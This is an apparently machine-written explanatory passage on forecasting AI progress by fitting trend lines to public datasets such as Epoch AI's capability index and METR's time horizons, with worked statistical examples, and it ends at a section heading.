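# Simple extrapolation of measured AI progress from public datasets

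## What is measured, what data exist, and what extrapolation means

Simple extrapolation means forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) from published measurements of past progress. A forecaster fits a straight line or another simple curve to a series of measurements, such as the test scores of successive AI models, and extends it to estimate later values. This requires a dataset and a spreadsheet, but no theory of why AI improves. The forecaster has to assume that the past trend will continue.

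A table from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI, illustrates simple extrapolation. Each row gives a model, its release date and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many tests into one number. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The version from early September 2026 includes thirteen record-setting "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first is OpenAI's o1-mini, released on September 12, 2024, with a score of 136.64. The last is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, with a score of 162.48. A least-squares line through the thirteen points (the line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points) rises 14.2 points a year, which agrees with Epoch's figure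 of 14. No model is more than about 2.2 points off the line. If extended, the line reaches 170 around January 2, 2027.

A score of 170 would put a model as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That score does not correspond to any particular real-world event, and the extrapolated day is falsely precise. Claude Fable 5's score has a 90% interval of 159.33 to 165.76, a width equal to more than five months of progress at the trend rate. The choice of rows affects the date far more. Epoch's line for non-reasoning models rises only 6 points a year, and extrapolating at that rate from the group's last record, GPT-4.5's 137.63 in February 2025, gives a date in the summer of 2030.

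The index's scale can also change after a forecast is made. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of publications, records a switch to a different statistical model for the index on November 4, 2026, so scores from the September table may not match later ones. By mid-November, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index. Keeping a dated copy of the source table makes it easier to check a forecast like this one later.

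### The basic terms

Such scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of the forecasting literature, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked it.) A single benchmark therefore often provides only a short trend to extrapolate.

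A benchmark can't distinguish among very weak models or among very strong ones. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, so a test can compare models only during the brief period when they score in its middle range. The usual remedy is a capability index, which estimates one score per model from its results on many benchmarks, so that even models that never took the same test can be compared on one scale. Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 59 benchmarks and reports it for 264 models.

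The forecast for January 2027 used only thirteen of those models. They form a frontier series, in which each model set a new record on a measure when it was released (here, a record among reasoning models). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) calls this the default choice in earlier analyses by Epoch and by METR, a research organization that tests AI models. A frontier series is suited to forecasting how good the best available model will be, but it leaves out nearly all the data and can't show how good typical or cheap models will be.

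The ECI rises by roughly equal steps, so a straight line fits it on an ordinary linear scale. Many other quantities in AI grow by multiplying, and forecasters plot these on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the gap from 1 to 10 is as wide as the gap from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage appears as a straight line on this scale, and its pace can be summarized by its doubling time. If it grows by a factor *g* each year, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln *g*. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the number of arithmetic operations used to train one) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which gives a doubling time of 0.43 years, or a little over five months. Epoch's 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold annual growth corresponds to doubling times between about six months and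 four and a half months.

The best-known doubling time in the field is for the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives values for models since 2019, which METR obtains by fitting a curve of success rate against task length. A two-hour 50% horizon means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, not that it can work unattended for two hours. The model typically finishes such a task several times faster than the expert. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

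### Three ways of forecasting AI

Extrapolation, in the strict sense, means fitting a curve to past values of a quantity and reading off later values, with no model of what causes the growth. Structural modelling instead derives the forecast from assumed causes, such as compute, spending and research effort. Expert judgement means surveying people for a date or a probability. Prediction markets belong with these surveys because a market price summarises what people believe, although Sarma and colleagues, who divide the field more finely, put them in a separate category.

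A structural model can predict a change of pace. If it includes a limit on investment, for example, its forecast changes when that limit is reached, while a fitted line continues at the same rate. But a fitted line relies on very few assumptions and is easier to check, because anyone can compare it with next month's data. Sarma and colleagues single out two structural models as shaping expectations across research, industry and government, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors (2020) and Tom Davidson's takeoff framework (2023). They recommend that independent groups stress-test influential models of this kind.

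Judgement has one advantage over both, because experts can estimate when machines will outperform humans at every task. People actually ask this question, and no dataset measures the answer directly. However, the estimates vary between surveys and with the wording of the question. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median reply in the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for full automation of labor, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2116. Framing a single definition differently can move the estimates by ten to fifteen years.

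Most published forecasts combine extrapolation with other kinds of reasoning. *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind and summarized in Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, first extended the trends in compute, power and data. It then used structural reasoning to examine whether bottlenecks would stop those trends, and only after that extrapolated performance in four fields, including software engineering and weather prediction.

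Judgement can also enter an extrapolation less visibly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures, starts with surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their coding speedup from AI at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times. The excess over 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Correcting for one model that was above Anthropic's long-term trend lengthens this to three and a half months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, settles on five months, partly because he defers to colleagues whose opinions he respects. The final figure looks like a measurement, but a good part of it is opinion. Including opinion may well improve the forecast, but it also makes it harder to work out why the forecast was wrong if it misses.

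*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) is closer to the pure method. It rebuilds the ECI with separate scores for four kinds of ability and adds human test-takers to the scale. If the trend on the fluid intelligence axis stays linear, it crosses the top human groups in 2027 and 2028. These dates also depend on where the model places the human groups. Four of its ten runs converged on a somewhat different placement, which shifts the crossing by anything from a few months to years.

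### Outputs, inputs and use

People extrapolate three kinds of measures. Outputs are the results of testing models: benchmark scores, capability indices and time horizons. Inputs are chiefly the compute developers use, along with how efficiently they use it and its price. Use covers what happens after release, such as revenue and the share of people or firms that have adopted AI.

Input series are the longest and have no ceiling. Epoch's database of AI models goes back to 1950, while the ECI leaves out everything before 2023 because the data are too sparse. But the growth rates of inputs depend heavily on what is counted. By Epoch's figures, the world's compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6 times. Price estimates vary even more. A September 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter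 estimates that the price of AI falls by a factor of 13 a year, while Epoch's general summary gives a factor of between 9 and 900 a year for the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, depending on the level. Epoch's *Rosetta Stone* infers efficiency by comparing capability scores with training compute, and concludes that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. Any error in the capability index therefore carries over into the efficiency trend.

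The data series on AI use are the newest. Epoch publishes data files on company revenue and two waves of polling on AI usage, from March and July 2026. A straight line always fits two points exactly, so its fit to the two polls is not evidence of a trend.

Growth in one group need not carry over into the next. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real work tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for employees. A forecast of an index value is a forecast of test results, and using it to predict work or revenue requires a further argument.

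### The public datasets

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, made the first broad attempt to collect such series in one place. It launched its AI Progress Measurement project in 2017, complaining that there was no good single place to find the best results on machine learning tests. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) merged a number of older collections, including a history of computer chess and Katja Grace's study of algorithmic progress, into a notebook with graphs for tasks ranging from image recognition to translation. A year later, when EFF had already stopped updating the notebook, Data Skeptic's *Progress in AI*, a post on a data science site, recommended it as the dataset to use "if you want to forecast trends in AI".

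Papers with Code, a website of leaderboards that linked each record score to its paper and code, lasted longer. Its owner, Meta, shut it down in July 2025. Codesota, a site that presents itself as the successor, reports in *Papers with Code* (2026) that the old address now redirects elsewhere and the leaderboards are gone. Much of the underlying data survives on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, whose *paperswithcode Archive* holds the old evaluation tables. In May 2026 Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, revived the site at a new address. His *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) counted about 3,000 results after the first week. AI agents extract the results from papers, and Rogge wrote on the forum Hacker News that he was, for the time being, the only person verifying them. The archive is the better source for a long historical series.

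The datasets still in active use are mostly newer. Epoch AI opened its benchmark archive in November 2024 and overhauled it the following February, as its *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes. METR publishes its raw time-horizon data with the analysis code. The ARC Prize Foundation scores models on ARC-AGI, a family of abstract puzzles that people find easy. Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly report that mainly compiles other groups' work, including Epoch's research.

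| Dataset | Maintainer | Years covered | Contents | Access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Progress Measurement | EFF | Up to 2017 | Scores in games, vision, speech and language | Notebook and JSON file | Frozen since 2017 |
| AI Index | Stanford University | Yearly since 2017 | Test results, investment, adoption, policy | Free report | Eighth edition in April 2025 |
| Papers with Code, original | Meta | Up to July 2025 | Leaderboards with papers and code | Archive at Hugging Face | Closed; archive static |
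| Papers with Code, revival | Rogge | Mostly recent models | About 3,000 results | Website | Relaunched May 2026 |
| AI Models | Epoch AI | 1950 to present | Compute, size, cost and hardware of over 3,200 systems | CSV, free with credit | Live |
| AI Benchmarking Hub and ECI | Epoch AI | 2023 to present (ECI) | Benchmark scores and the index | CSV and Python, free with credit | Live; new ECI method November 2026 |
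| Time horizons | METR | 2019 to present | 50% and 80% horizons on over a hundred tasks | Raw data and code | Last model added May 8, 2026 (as of August) |
| ARC-AGI results | ARC Prize Foundation | 2024 to present | Scores on abstract puzzles | Public leaderboard | Live in September 2026 |

The data are easy to obtain but can be incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) lets anyone who credits the source reuse Epoch's data, although results that Epoch takes from other projects keep their original licenses. METR says that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. Each evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and as of August 2026 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no published horizon. A frontier series can therefore omit a record-setting model with no sign in the file that it is missing.

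Old values change too. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates in March 2026. Epoch found errors in about four in ten problems in the first version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics, and now rescales scores from that version before they enter the index.

The datasets are also not independent. The ECI's 59 inputs include METR's time horizons and the scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so when the ECI and the time horizon both show progress speeding up, that is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent measures would provide.

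Still, a reader with a spreadsheet can download enough data in an afternoon to redo the January 2027 calculation or replace it with a better one. How much the reader can learn about the course of AI from these tables with simple tools depends partly on how they fit a trend line to the data.

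## Fitting a trend and extending it, step by step

Before fitting a line, a forecaster chooses which models to include and how far back to start, and much of the disagreement between trend forecasts comes from these two choices. METR's time horizon is a good quantity to practise on because METR publishes the values and has fitted lines to them over several periods.

### From a table of values to a date

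The forecaster first takes the logarithm of the time horizon, because the horizon is always positive, has no maximum and has grown exponentially. A fit to the raw minutes would depend almost entirely on the newest models. A 20% error is less than a minute for GPT-4, whose horizon is 3.5 minutes, but more than an hour for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 320 minutes. On a logarithmic scale the two errors are the same size, which suits the data because METR (2026) describes the uncertainty in a single horizon as often a factor of two in either direction. Base 2 is convenient because each unit is one doubling. A percentage score needs a different curve because it can't exceed 100%.

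Each value also needs a date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's measure, uses the day the developer first announced the model. Applying this rule still takes some judgement. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 when METR ran its tests, so METR used a substitute that OpenAI advertises as equivalent, and gave it GPT-3's date.

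The line to fit is

log₂ *H* = *a* + *b* × *t*

where *H* is the horizon and *t* the release date in days. Writing *y* for log₂ *H* and a bar for an average, the least-squares slope is

*b* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

The SLOPE function in a spreadsheet returns this number directly. It is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time *T* is 1/*b*. (With natural logarithms it would be ln 2 / *b*.)

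Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates the horizons. The dates come in only when someone plots the results, so the exponential growth shown by the straight line is an empirical finding, not something built into the data.

To get a date for some target, the forecaster counts the doublings still to come and multiplies by the doubling time:

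date = *t*₀ + *T* × log₂(target / current)

Going from one hour to eight hours takes three doublings, for example, or 600 days at a doubling time of 200 days.

The "current" value can be the newest measurement or the fitted line's value on the same day. The two give different dates when the newest model is off the line. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days and a central estimate of mid-2029 for a horizon of one working month (167 hours). The best model in their data, OpenAI's o3, was well above their line. Starting from o3's 110 minutes with the same doubling time gives December 2028, about half a year earlier. The line is the safer start if the newest value is probably a lucky measurement, but the newest value is better if progress has really sped up, because the line is then out of date.

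The target's unit also needs checking. A working month is 167 hours because it counts only hours worked. Entering a calendar month of about 730 hours instead adds about two doublings, which at a doubling time of 131 days makes the projected date about nine months later.

### A worked example with five models

In January 2026 METR released a new version of its estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The table lists five models from that version. The last column gives the value of the least-squares line on each model's release date.

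| Model | Release date | Days after GPT-4 | 50% horizon in minutes (METR's interval) | log₂ of horizon | Fitted line, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 0 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 1.81 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 713 | 60 (32–106) | 5.91 | 87 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 764 | 121 (74–201) | 6.92 | 110 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 877 | 214 (117–480) | 7.74 | 184 |
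| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 986 | 320 (170–729) | 8.32 | 303 |

The average date is day 668 and the average logarithm is 6.14. The numerator of the slope formula is 3,987 and the denominator is 602,270, so the slope is 0.00662 doublings a day and the doubling time is about 151 days.

Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, on February 5, 2026, which is day 1,059. The line's height on that day is 6.14 + 0.00662 × (1,059 − 668), or 8.73. The forecast is therefore 2^8.73, or about 424 minutes, a little over 7 hours. METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes, which is 1.7 times the forecast. The line doesn't reach that length until almost four months after the release.

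Five points are enough to teach the method but too few for a serious forecast. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is also inexact, because METR's January values contain a statistical mistake that it corrected in March 2026, while the Opus 4.6 figure is corrected. According to METR, the mistake tended to raise the horizons of strong models, by up to a fifth for recent ones, and to lower those of weak models, so the January values make growth look slightly too fast. Corrected values would give a flatter line and a lower forecast, so the real miss was probably somewhat larger.

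On the other hand, the result for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on a handful of tasks. When METR leaves out the tasks it has published, about 15% of the total, the model's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly the forecast. The same cut changes the horizons of most other models by only 5 to 10%. METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the public tasks, and thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. I would not call the forecast a success based on the lower figure, but a single measured value is an unreliable standard for judging it.

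### How wide the range should be

A forecast of 7 hours needs a range around it. The usual formula for a prediction interval, in doublings above and below the line, is

*k* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*t*₁ − *t̄*)² / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²)

Here *n* is the number of models, *t*₁ is the date of the forecast, and *s* is the typical distance of the points from the line, which is 0.35 doublings in the example. The multiplier *k* comes from Student's *t*-distribution. For a 90% interval, it is 2.35 with five points and falls toward 1.64 as the number of points grows. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of new models around the line, and the other two terms account for uncertainty about the line itself. The last term grows as the forecast moves away from the data.

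For February 5, 2026, the formula gives a margin of 0.99 doublings, almost exactly a factor of two each way, so the 90% prediction interval runs from about 3.6 to 14 hours. Without the 1 under the root, the range shrinks to between 4.8 and 10.4 hours. That narrower range covers where the true line might be, but forecasters sometimes mistakenly report it as the range for the next model. The result for Opus 4.6 is above the narrow range but inside the wide one. With so few points, a result this far above the line is unremarkable and is weak evidence of faster progress.

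A forecaster finds the interval for the doubling time by computing the interval for the slope and inverting both ends. In the example, this gives 130 to 180 days around the estimate of 151. The interval is lopsided because the doubling time is one divided by the slope. If the slope's interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no growth and the doubling time has no upper limit.

The formula assumes that the errors in different models' horizons are independent, but in METR's data they are not. If the tasks that take people an hour happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon. Their doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. But if every horizon is estimated at twice its true length, the doubling time stays the same and the forecast date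 for any fixed target is one doubling time too early.

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much randomly changing the data shifts the projected date of the 167-hour horizon. They made 10,000 changes of each kind, drawing different tasks, runs or models and adding noise to the human working times. The 80% interval was about two years wide. It leaves out any future change in the trend and any difference between the test tasks and real work. They write that these account for most of their uncertainty, so the interval is best read as a minimum.

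### Which models to include

GPT-4 largely determines the slope in the worked example, because it is nearly two years older than the other four models. Leaving out any one of the 2025 models changes the doubling time only slightly, to between 150 and 153 days. Leaving out GPT-4 shortens it to 120 days and raises the forecast for Opus 4.6 to 9 hours. Even ordinary revisions to GPT-4's value affect the result. It was 5.4 minutes on METR's older set of tasks instead of 3.5, and using the older value lengthens the doubling time to 169 days.

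Adding a model can matter as much. METR's January table gives 3.6 minutes for a GPT-4 update that OpenAI released in November 2023. That beats the previous record by a tenth of a minute, so a strict list of record-setters would include it. Adding it shortens the doubling time from 151 to 137 days.

A frontier series has so few points that one early outlier can change the whole result. If an early model's score is far too high by accident, it raises the left end of the line and makes growth look slow. It also excludes later models that fail to beat the false record, even though their scores are evidence that the early score was wrong.

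Forecasters can expose this weakness by bootstrapping. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, picking rows at random with repetition, so some rows can appear more than once and others not at all. They then fit the line, record the result and repeat the process many times. The spread of the results shows how much the forecast depends on individual rows. With the five models above, GPT-4 is missing from about a third of the draws, and the doubling time in those draws can range from 50 to 188 days. Bootstrapping doesn't correct a bad data point, but it keeps forecasters from being overconfident in a result that depends on one.

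Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, used the method on a field with even less data. They collected 39 papers on one type of quantum computer and tracked the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and the error rate. They drew 1,000 new datasets and selected the records in each only after drawing it. This order matters because when an outlier is absent from a draw, which happens about 36% of the time with 39 papers, the systems it had outperformed can become records. They took the 5%, 50% and 95% points of the 1,000 fits as their forecast, which has a quantum computer able to break a common form of encryption arriving between mid-2039 and mid-2058, with a median of early 2050.

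They then tested the method by fitting only the data up to 2015, 2016, 2017 or 2018 and forecasting the records of the following years. One of the ten actual values fell outside its 90% interval, which is the expected rate. This is mild support at best, since the ten tests share most of their data and cover only four years. Fitting all the papers instead of only the records gave much later dates, because that line follows the typical system rather than the best one.

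METR's bootstrap mainly resamples the tasks, so its intervals show how much the estimates would change with a different set of tasks, but not how much the trend depends on including GPT-4 among the models.

A selection rule can also let in models by accident. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) projects AI capabilities to 2030 from METR's 80% horizons. Of the 32 models with data, it fits the trend to the ten whose names contain "gpt". These include four versions of GPT-4 as well as GPT-4o, and gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The rule excludes every Claude model and OpenAI's o3. It also excludes GPT-3, presumably because METR's substitute for it has "davinci" in its name.

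In this case the rule had little effect on the rate. The ten models give a doubling time of about 7 months, and all 32 give 6.8 months. Small differences in doubling time still compound over a long projection. O'Neill and colleagues expect AI in 2030 to be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, measured by the length of task it can complete, which is a little over 12 doublings. If the doubling time were one tenth shorter, the same period would give a factor of nearly 13,000.

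O'Neill and colleagues also selected among the data series. They fitted exponential curves to 298 series on AI, from patents to investment, and kept the 158 that passed tests such as a reasonably close fit and a positive doubling time. They plot twelve of these in a chart of AI's exponential growth and describe them in the caption as selected measures that grow exponentially. The chart shows how fast those measures grow, but not how common such growth is, because a series that stagnated could not have passed the tests.

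METR selects which models to test before the forecaster sees the data. For its January update, it re-tested only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been so far behind the best models at release that METR thought them unlikely to affect the trend. When METR chooses new models to test, it gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes it follows its curiosity. The published list is a reasonable sample of leading models, but METR didn't compile it to fit a trend line.

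### How far back to start

The starting year also determines which models are included, and with METR's data this choice has the largest effect of all. The table shows METR's doubling times for three periods, with its older and newer sets of tasks. The last column starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on November 24, 2025, and applies the doubling time from the newer tasks. The target of 167 hours (10,020 minutes) is 4.97 doublings away.

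| Models released since | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | February 2027 |

The three dates span almost a year and a half, although they come from the same data source, starting value and formula. The interval for a single period doesn't cover this spread. METR's range of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023 gives dates from May 2027 to February 2028, and the other two periods both give dates outside those.

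METR's newer set of tasks steepened the line by lowering the estimates for early models and raising those for recent ones. The trend since 2019 is hardly steeper, but METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used their old values instead.

Doubling times were already getting shorter before the new tasks. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Some readers have since treated the fastest rate as the current one. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, does this and takes the rate as a sign that human-level AI may be about three years away. But the same post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, and if it does, extending the fast line for several years would overestimate progress.

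Using a short period leaves out conditions that no longer apply, but it makes the slope less precise. If developers release models at a steady pace, halving the period makes the slope's uncertainty almost three times as large, because there are half as many points and they span half the time. Kwa and colleagues put little confidence in the faster trend because they had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025.

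The best defence is a reason for the starting year that doesn't depend on the slope it produces. Sevilla and Riedel faced the same problem, since starting in 2014 instead of 2007 gave them much earlier dates. They had a technical reason to start in 2014, when machines of their chosen type first had more than two qubits. They still used the longer period for their main forecast, but published the other result beside it and wrote that the difference lowered their confidence in the main forecast.

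For METR's data, the since-2023 line is a sensible middle choice, with the other two dates reported next to it. A forecaster starting now should also look for values newer than January's. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, together with its warning about horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The line can be extended to 167 hours, but METR's current tasks could not show whether a model had reached that horizon, because none of them takes a person more than 30 hours.

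## Test scores, and how they are joined into one scale

A forecaster can't extend a test score in the same way as a time horizon, because scores must stay between 0% and 100%. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, one leading model scored 3.0% in May 2025 and another scored 84.6% in February 2026, a gain of about nine percentage points a month. A straight line through these two scores passes 100% in April 2026 and reaches 148% by September.

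Forecasters therefore usually fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. It is almost flat near 0%, steepest at 50% and almost flat again near 100%:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *b* × *t*)))

Here *p* is the score as a fraction, *t* is the date, and *a* and *b* set the curve's position and steepness. Converting each score to its logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), turns the curve into the straight line *a* + *b* × *t*. A score of 50% has a logit of 0. The forecaster extends the line and converts the result back to a percentage.

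| Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Logit | Gain per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | −3.48 | |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | 1.70 | 0.58 |
| September 2026 | 95.0% (OpenAI's own figure) | 2.94 | 0.18 |

If the scores followed a logistic curve, the monthly gain would be the same in both periods, but it fell by more than two thirds. Extending the first period's rate would have given a prediction of 99.7% for September 2026. OpenAI's model scored less than five percentage points below that, but it failed about fifteen times as many puzzles as predicted.

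This bend could have causes other than slower AI progress. If faulty puzzles made it impossible to score above 95.2%, the curve would have to level off there instead of at 100%, and the same three scores would lie almost on a straight line, with monthly gains of 0.61 and 0.58. That ceiling is hypothetical, but three scores are too few to rule it out. The last few puzzles could also be much harder than the rest, or OpenAI's test conditions could differ from those used for the earlier scores.

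Scores near the floor are even less useful. On a test with 100 questions, a model that gets three right instead of one gains 1.1 logits, as much as a model that goes from 50% to 75%. A gain of two questions could easily be luck, unlike a gain of twenty-five. If every model scores between 0% and 3%, the forecaster has no reliable slope to extend.

Some tests have a floor above 0%. Random guessing gets about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a forecaster should subtract 25 points and divide by 75 before fitting the curve. A raw score of 40% then becomes 20%.

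A logistic extrapolation works best while the leading models score in the middle of a test's range, as they still do on some tests. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the model scores 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. The model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work.

### Why a single test makes a poor series

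Models now pass quickly through the middle range of a benchmark's scores. When Epoch launched FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%. That leaves time for only a few models to set records between the floor and the ceiling.

The two scores also come from different sets of problems. The launch set had 50 problems, 5% of which is two or three. Epoch's corrected set, from June 2026, has 43. Small differences matter at the top of such a short test. Going from 41 to 42 correct answers adds 0.72 logits, almost eight times what one more correct answer adds near 50%. Rounding matters too. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the Tier 4 score as 98%, while Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, gives 97.6%. In logits, that difference equals a gain of almost five percentage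 points near 50%.

Wrong answer keys can lower a benchmark's ceiling. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix problems in real software, and automated tests check their solutions. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, all of which models had often failed to solve, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those audited, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model could therefore solve every problem correctly and score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the expected solution can pass a faulty test that rejects a different correct solution, so near the top, a higher score may reflect better memory instead of better programming. Epoch has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September 2026.

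The software around a model can matter more than any of this. This software, called a test harness, presents the tasks, passes the model's actions to the test and manages what the model can see of its earlier work. OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the next version of the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation measured that score with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. On the same day, it measured 62.7% with its standard harness, which it treats as the like-for-like figure. The gap is 6.4 logits, the same as the rise on ARC-AGI-2 from May 2025 to September 2026. A forecaster who mixes scores from the two harnesses in one series could therefore mistake a change of software for more than a year of progress.

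The scoring rule can even change which model is ahead. For AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, Anthropic lists both the percentage of points earned under a marking scheme and an Elo rating, which ranks competitors by their wins and losses against each other. The model with the highest percentage, 66.1%, has an Elo rating of 1785, while a model with 61.2% has the highest rating, 1800.

When models saturate a test, a forecaster can switch to a harder one, but scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable. The same model might get 90% on the old test and 10% on the new one. To track progress across both tests, the forecaster needs a way to convert their scores to one scale.

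### One scale for many tests

In December 2025 Epoch AI proposed a conversion in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which it wrote with two researchers from Google DeepMind and with that company's funding. The method resembles an item response model, which educational testers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. This makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. In Epoch's version, AI models are the students and each benchmark plays the part of a question that can earn partial credit:

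score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α_b* × (*C_m* − *D_b*))

- *m* is an AI model and *b* is a benchmark.
- *C_m* is the model's capability.
- *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability.
- *α_b* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A more capable model should score higher, and the slope determines how much higher. Taking the logit of both sides gives logit(score) = *α_b* × (*C_m* − *D_b*), so each score measures the distance between one model's capability and one benchmark's difficulty.

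The scores don't determine where zero falls on the scale or how large its units are. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also gives the same predictions. Epoch's paper therefore sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. WinoGrande tests common-sense language understanding. The scores then determine all the other values, provided that enough models have scores on more than one benchmark.

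In an example with one easy test and one hard test, developers release models A, B and C one year apart. A has a score only on the easy test, C only on the hard test, and B on both. By convention, the easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability is 0. B scores 80%, and the logit of 80% is 1.39, so its capability is 1.39. B scores 20% on the hard test, and the logit of 20% is −1.39. If the hard test's slope is also 1, its difficulty is 1.39 above B's capability, or 2.77. C scores 80% on the hard test, so its capability is 1.39 above the test's difficulty, or 4.16. A and C never took the same test, but they can be compared because B took both.

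The calculation assumed a slope for the hard test. If the slope is 2, each of the last two steps is half as long.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability if the hard test's slope is 1 | Capability if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | | 0 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| C | | 80% | 4.16 | 2.77 |

Both versions fit all four scores exactly. In the first version, progress was twice as fast in the second year as in the first year. In the second version, the pace was the same in both years.

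A second model that took both tests could in principle show which slope is right. If A also took the hard test, it should score 5.9% with a slope of 1 and 1.5% with a slope of 2. On a test with 50 questions, that is the difference between about three correct answers and about one. Giving C the easy test has the same problem near the ceiling, where the two predictions are 94.1% and 98.5%. The results that connect an old test to a much harder new one tend to be close to the floor or the ceiling, where scores are least informative. A reliable connection needs many models and tests whose difficulties are close together.

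### Fitting the real scores

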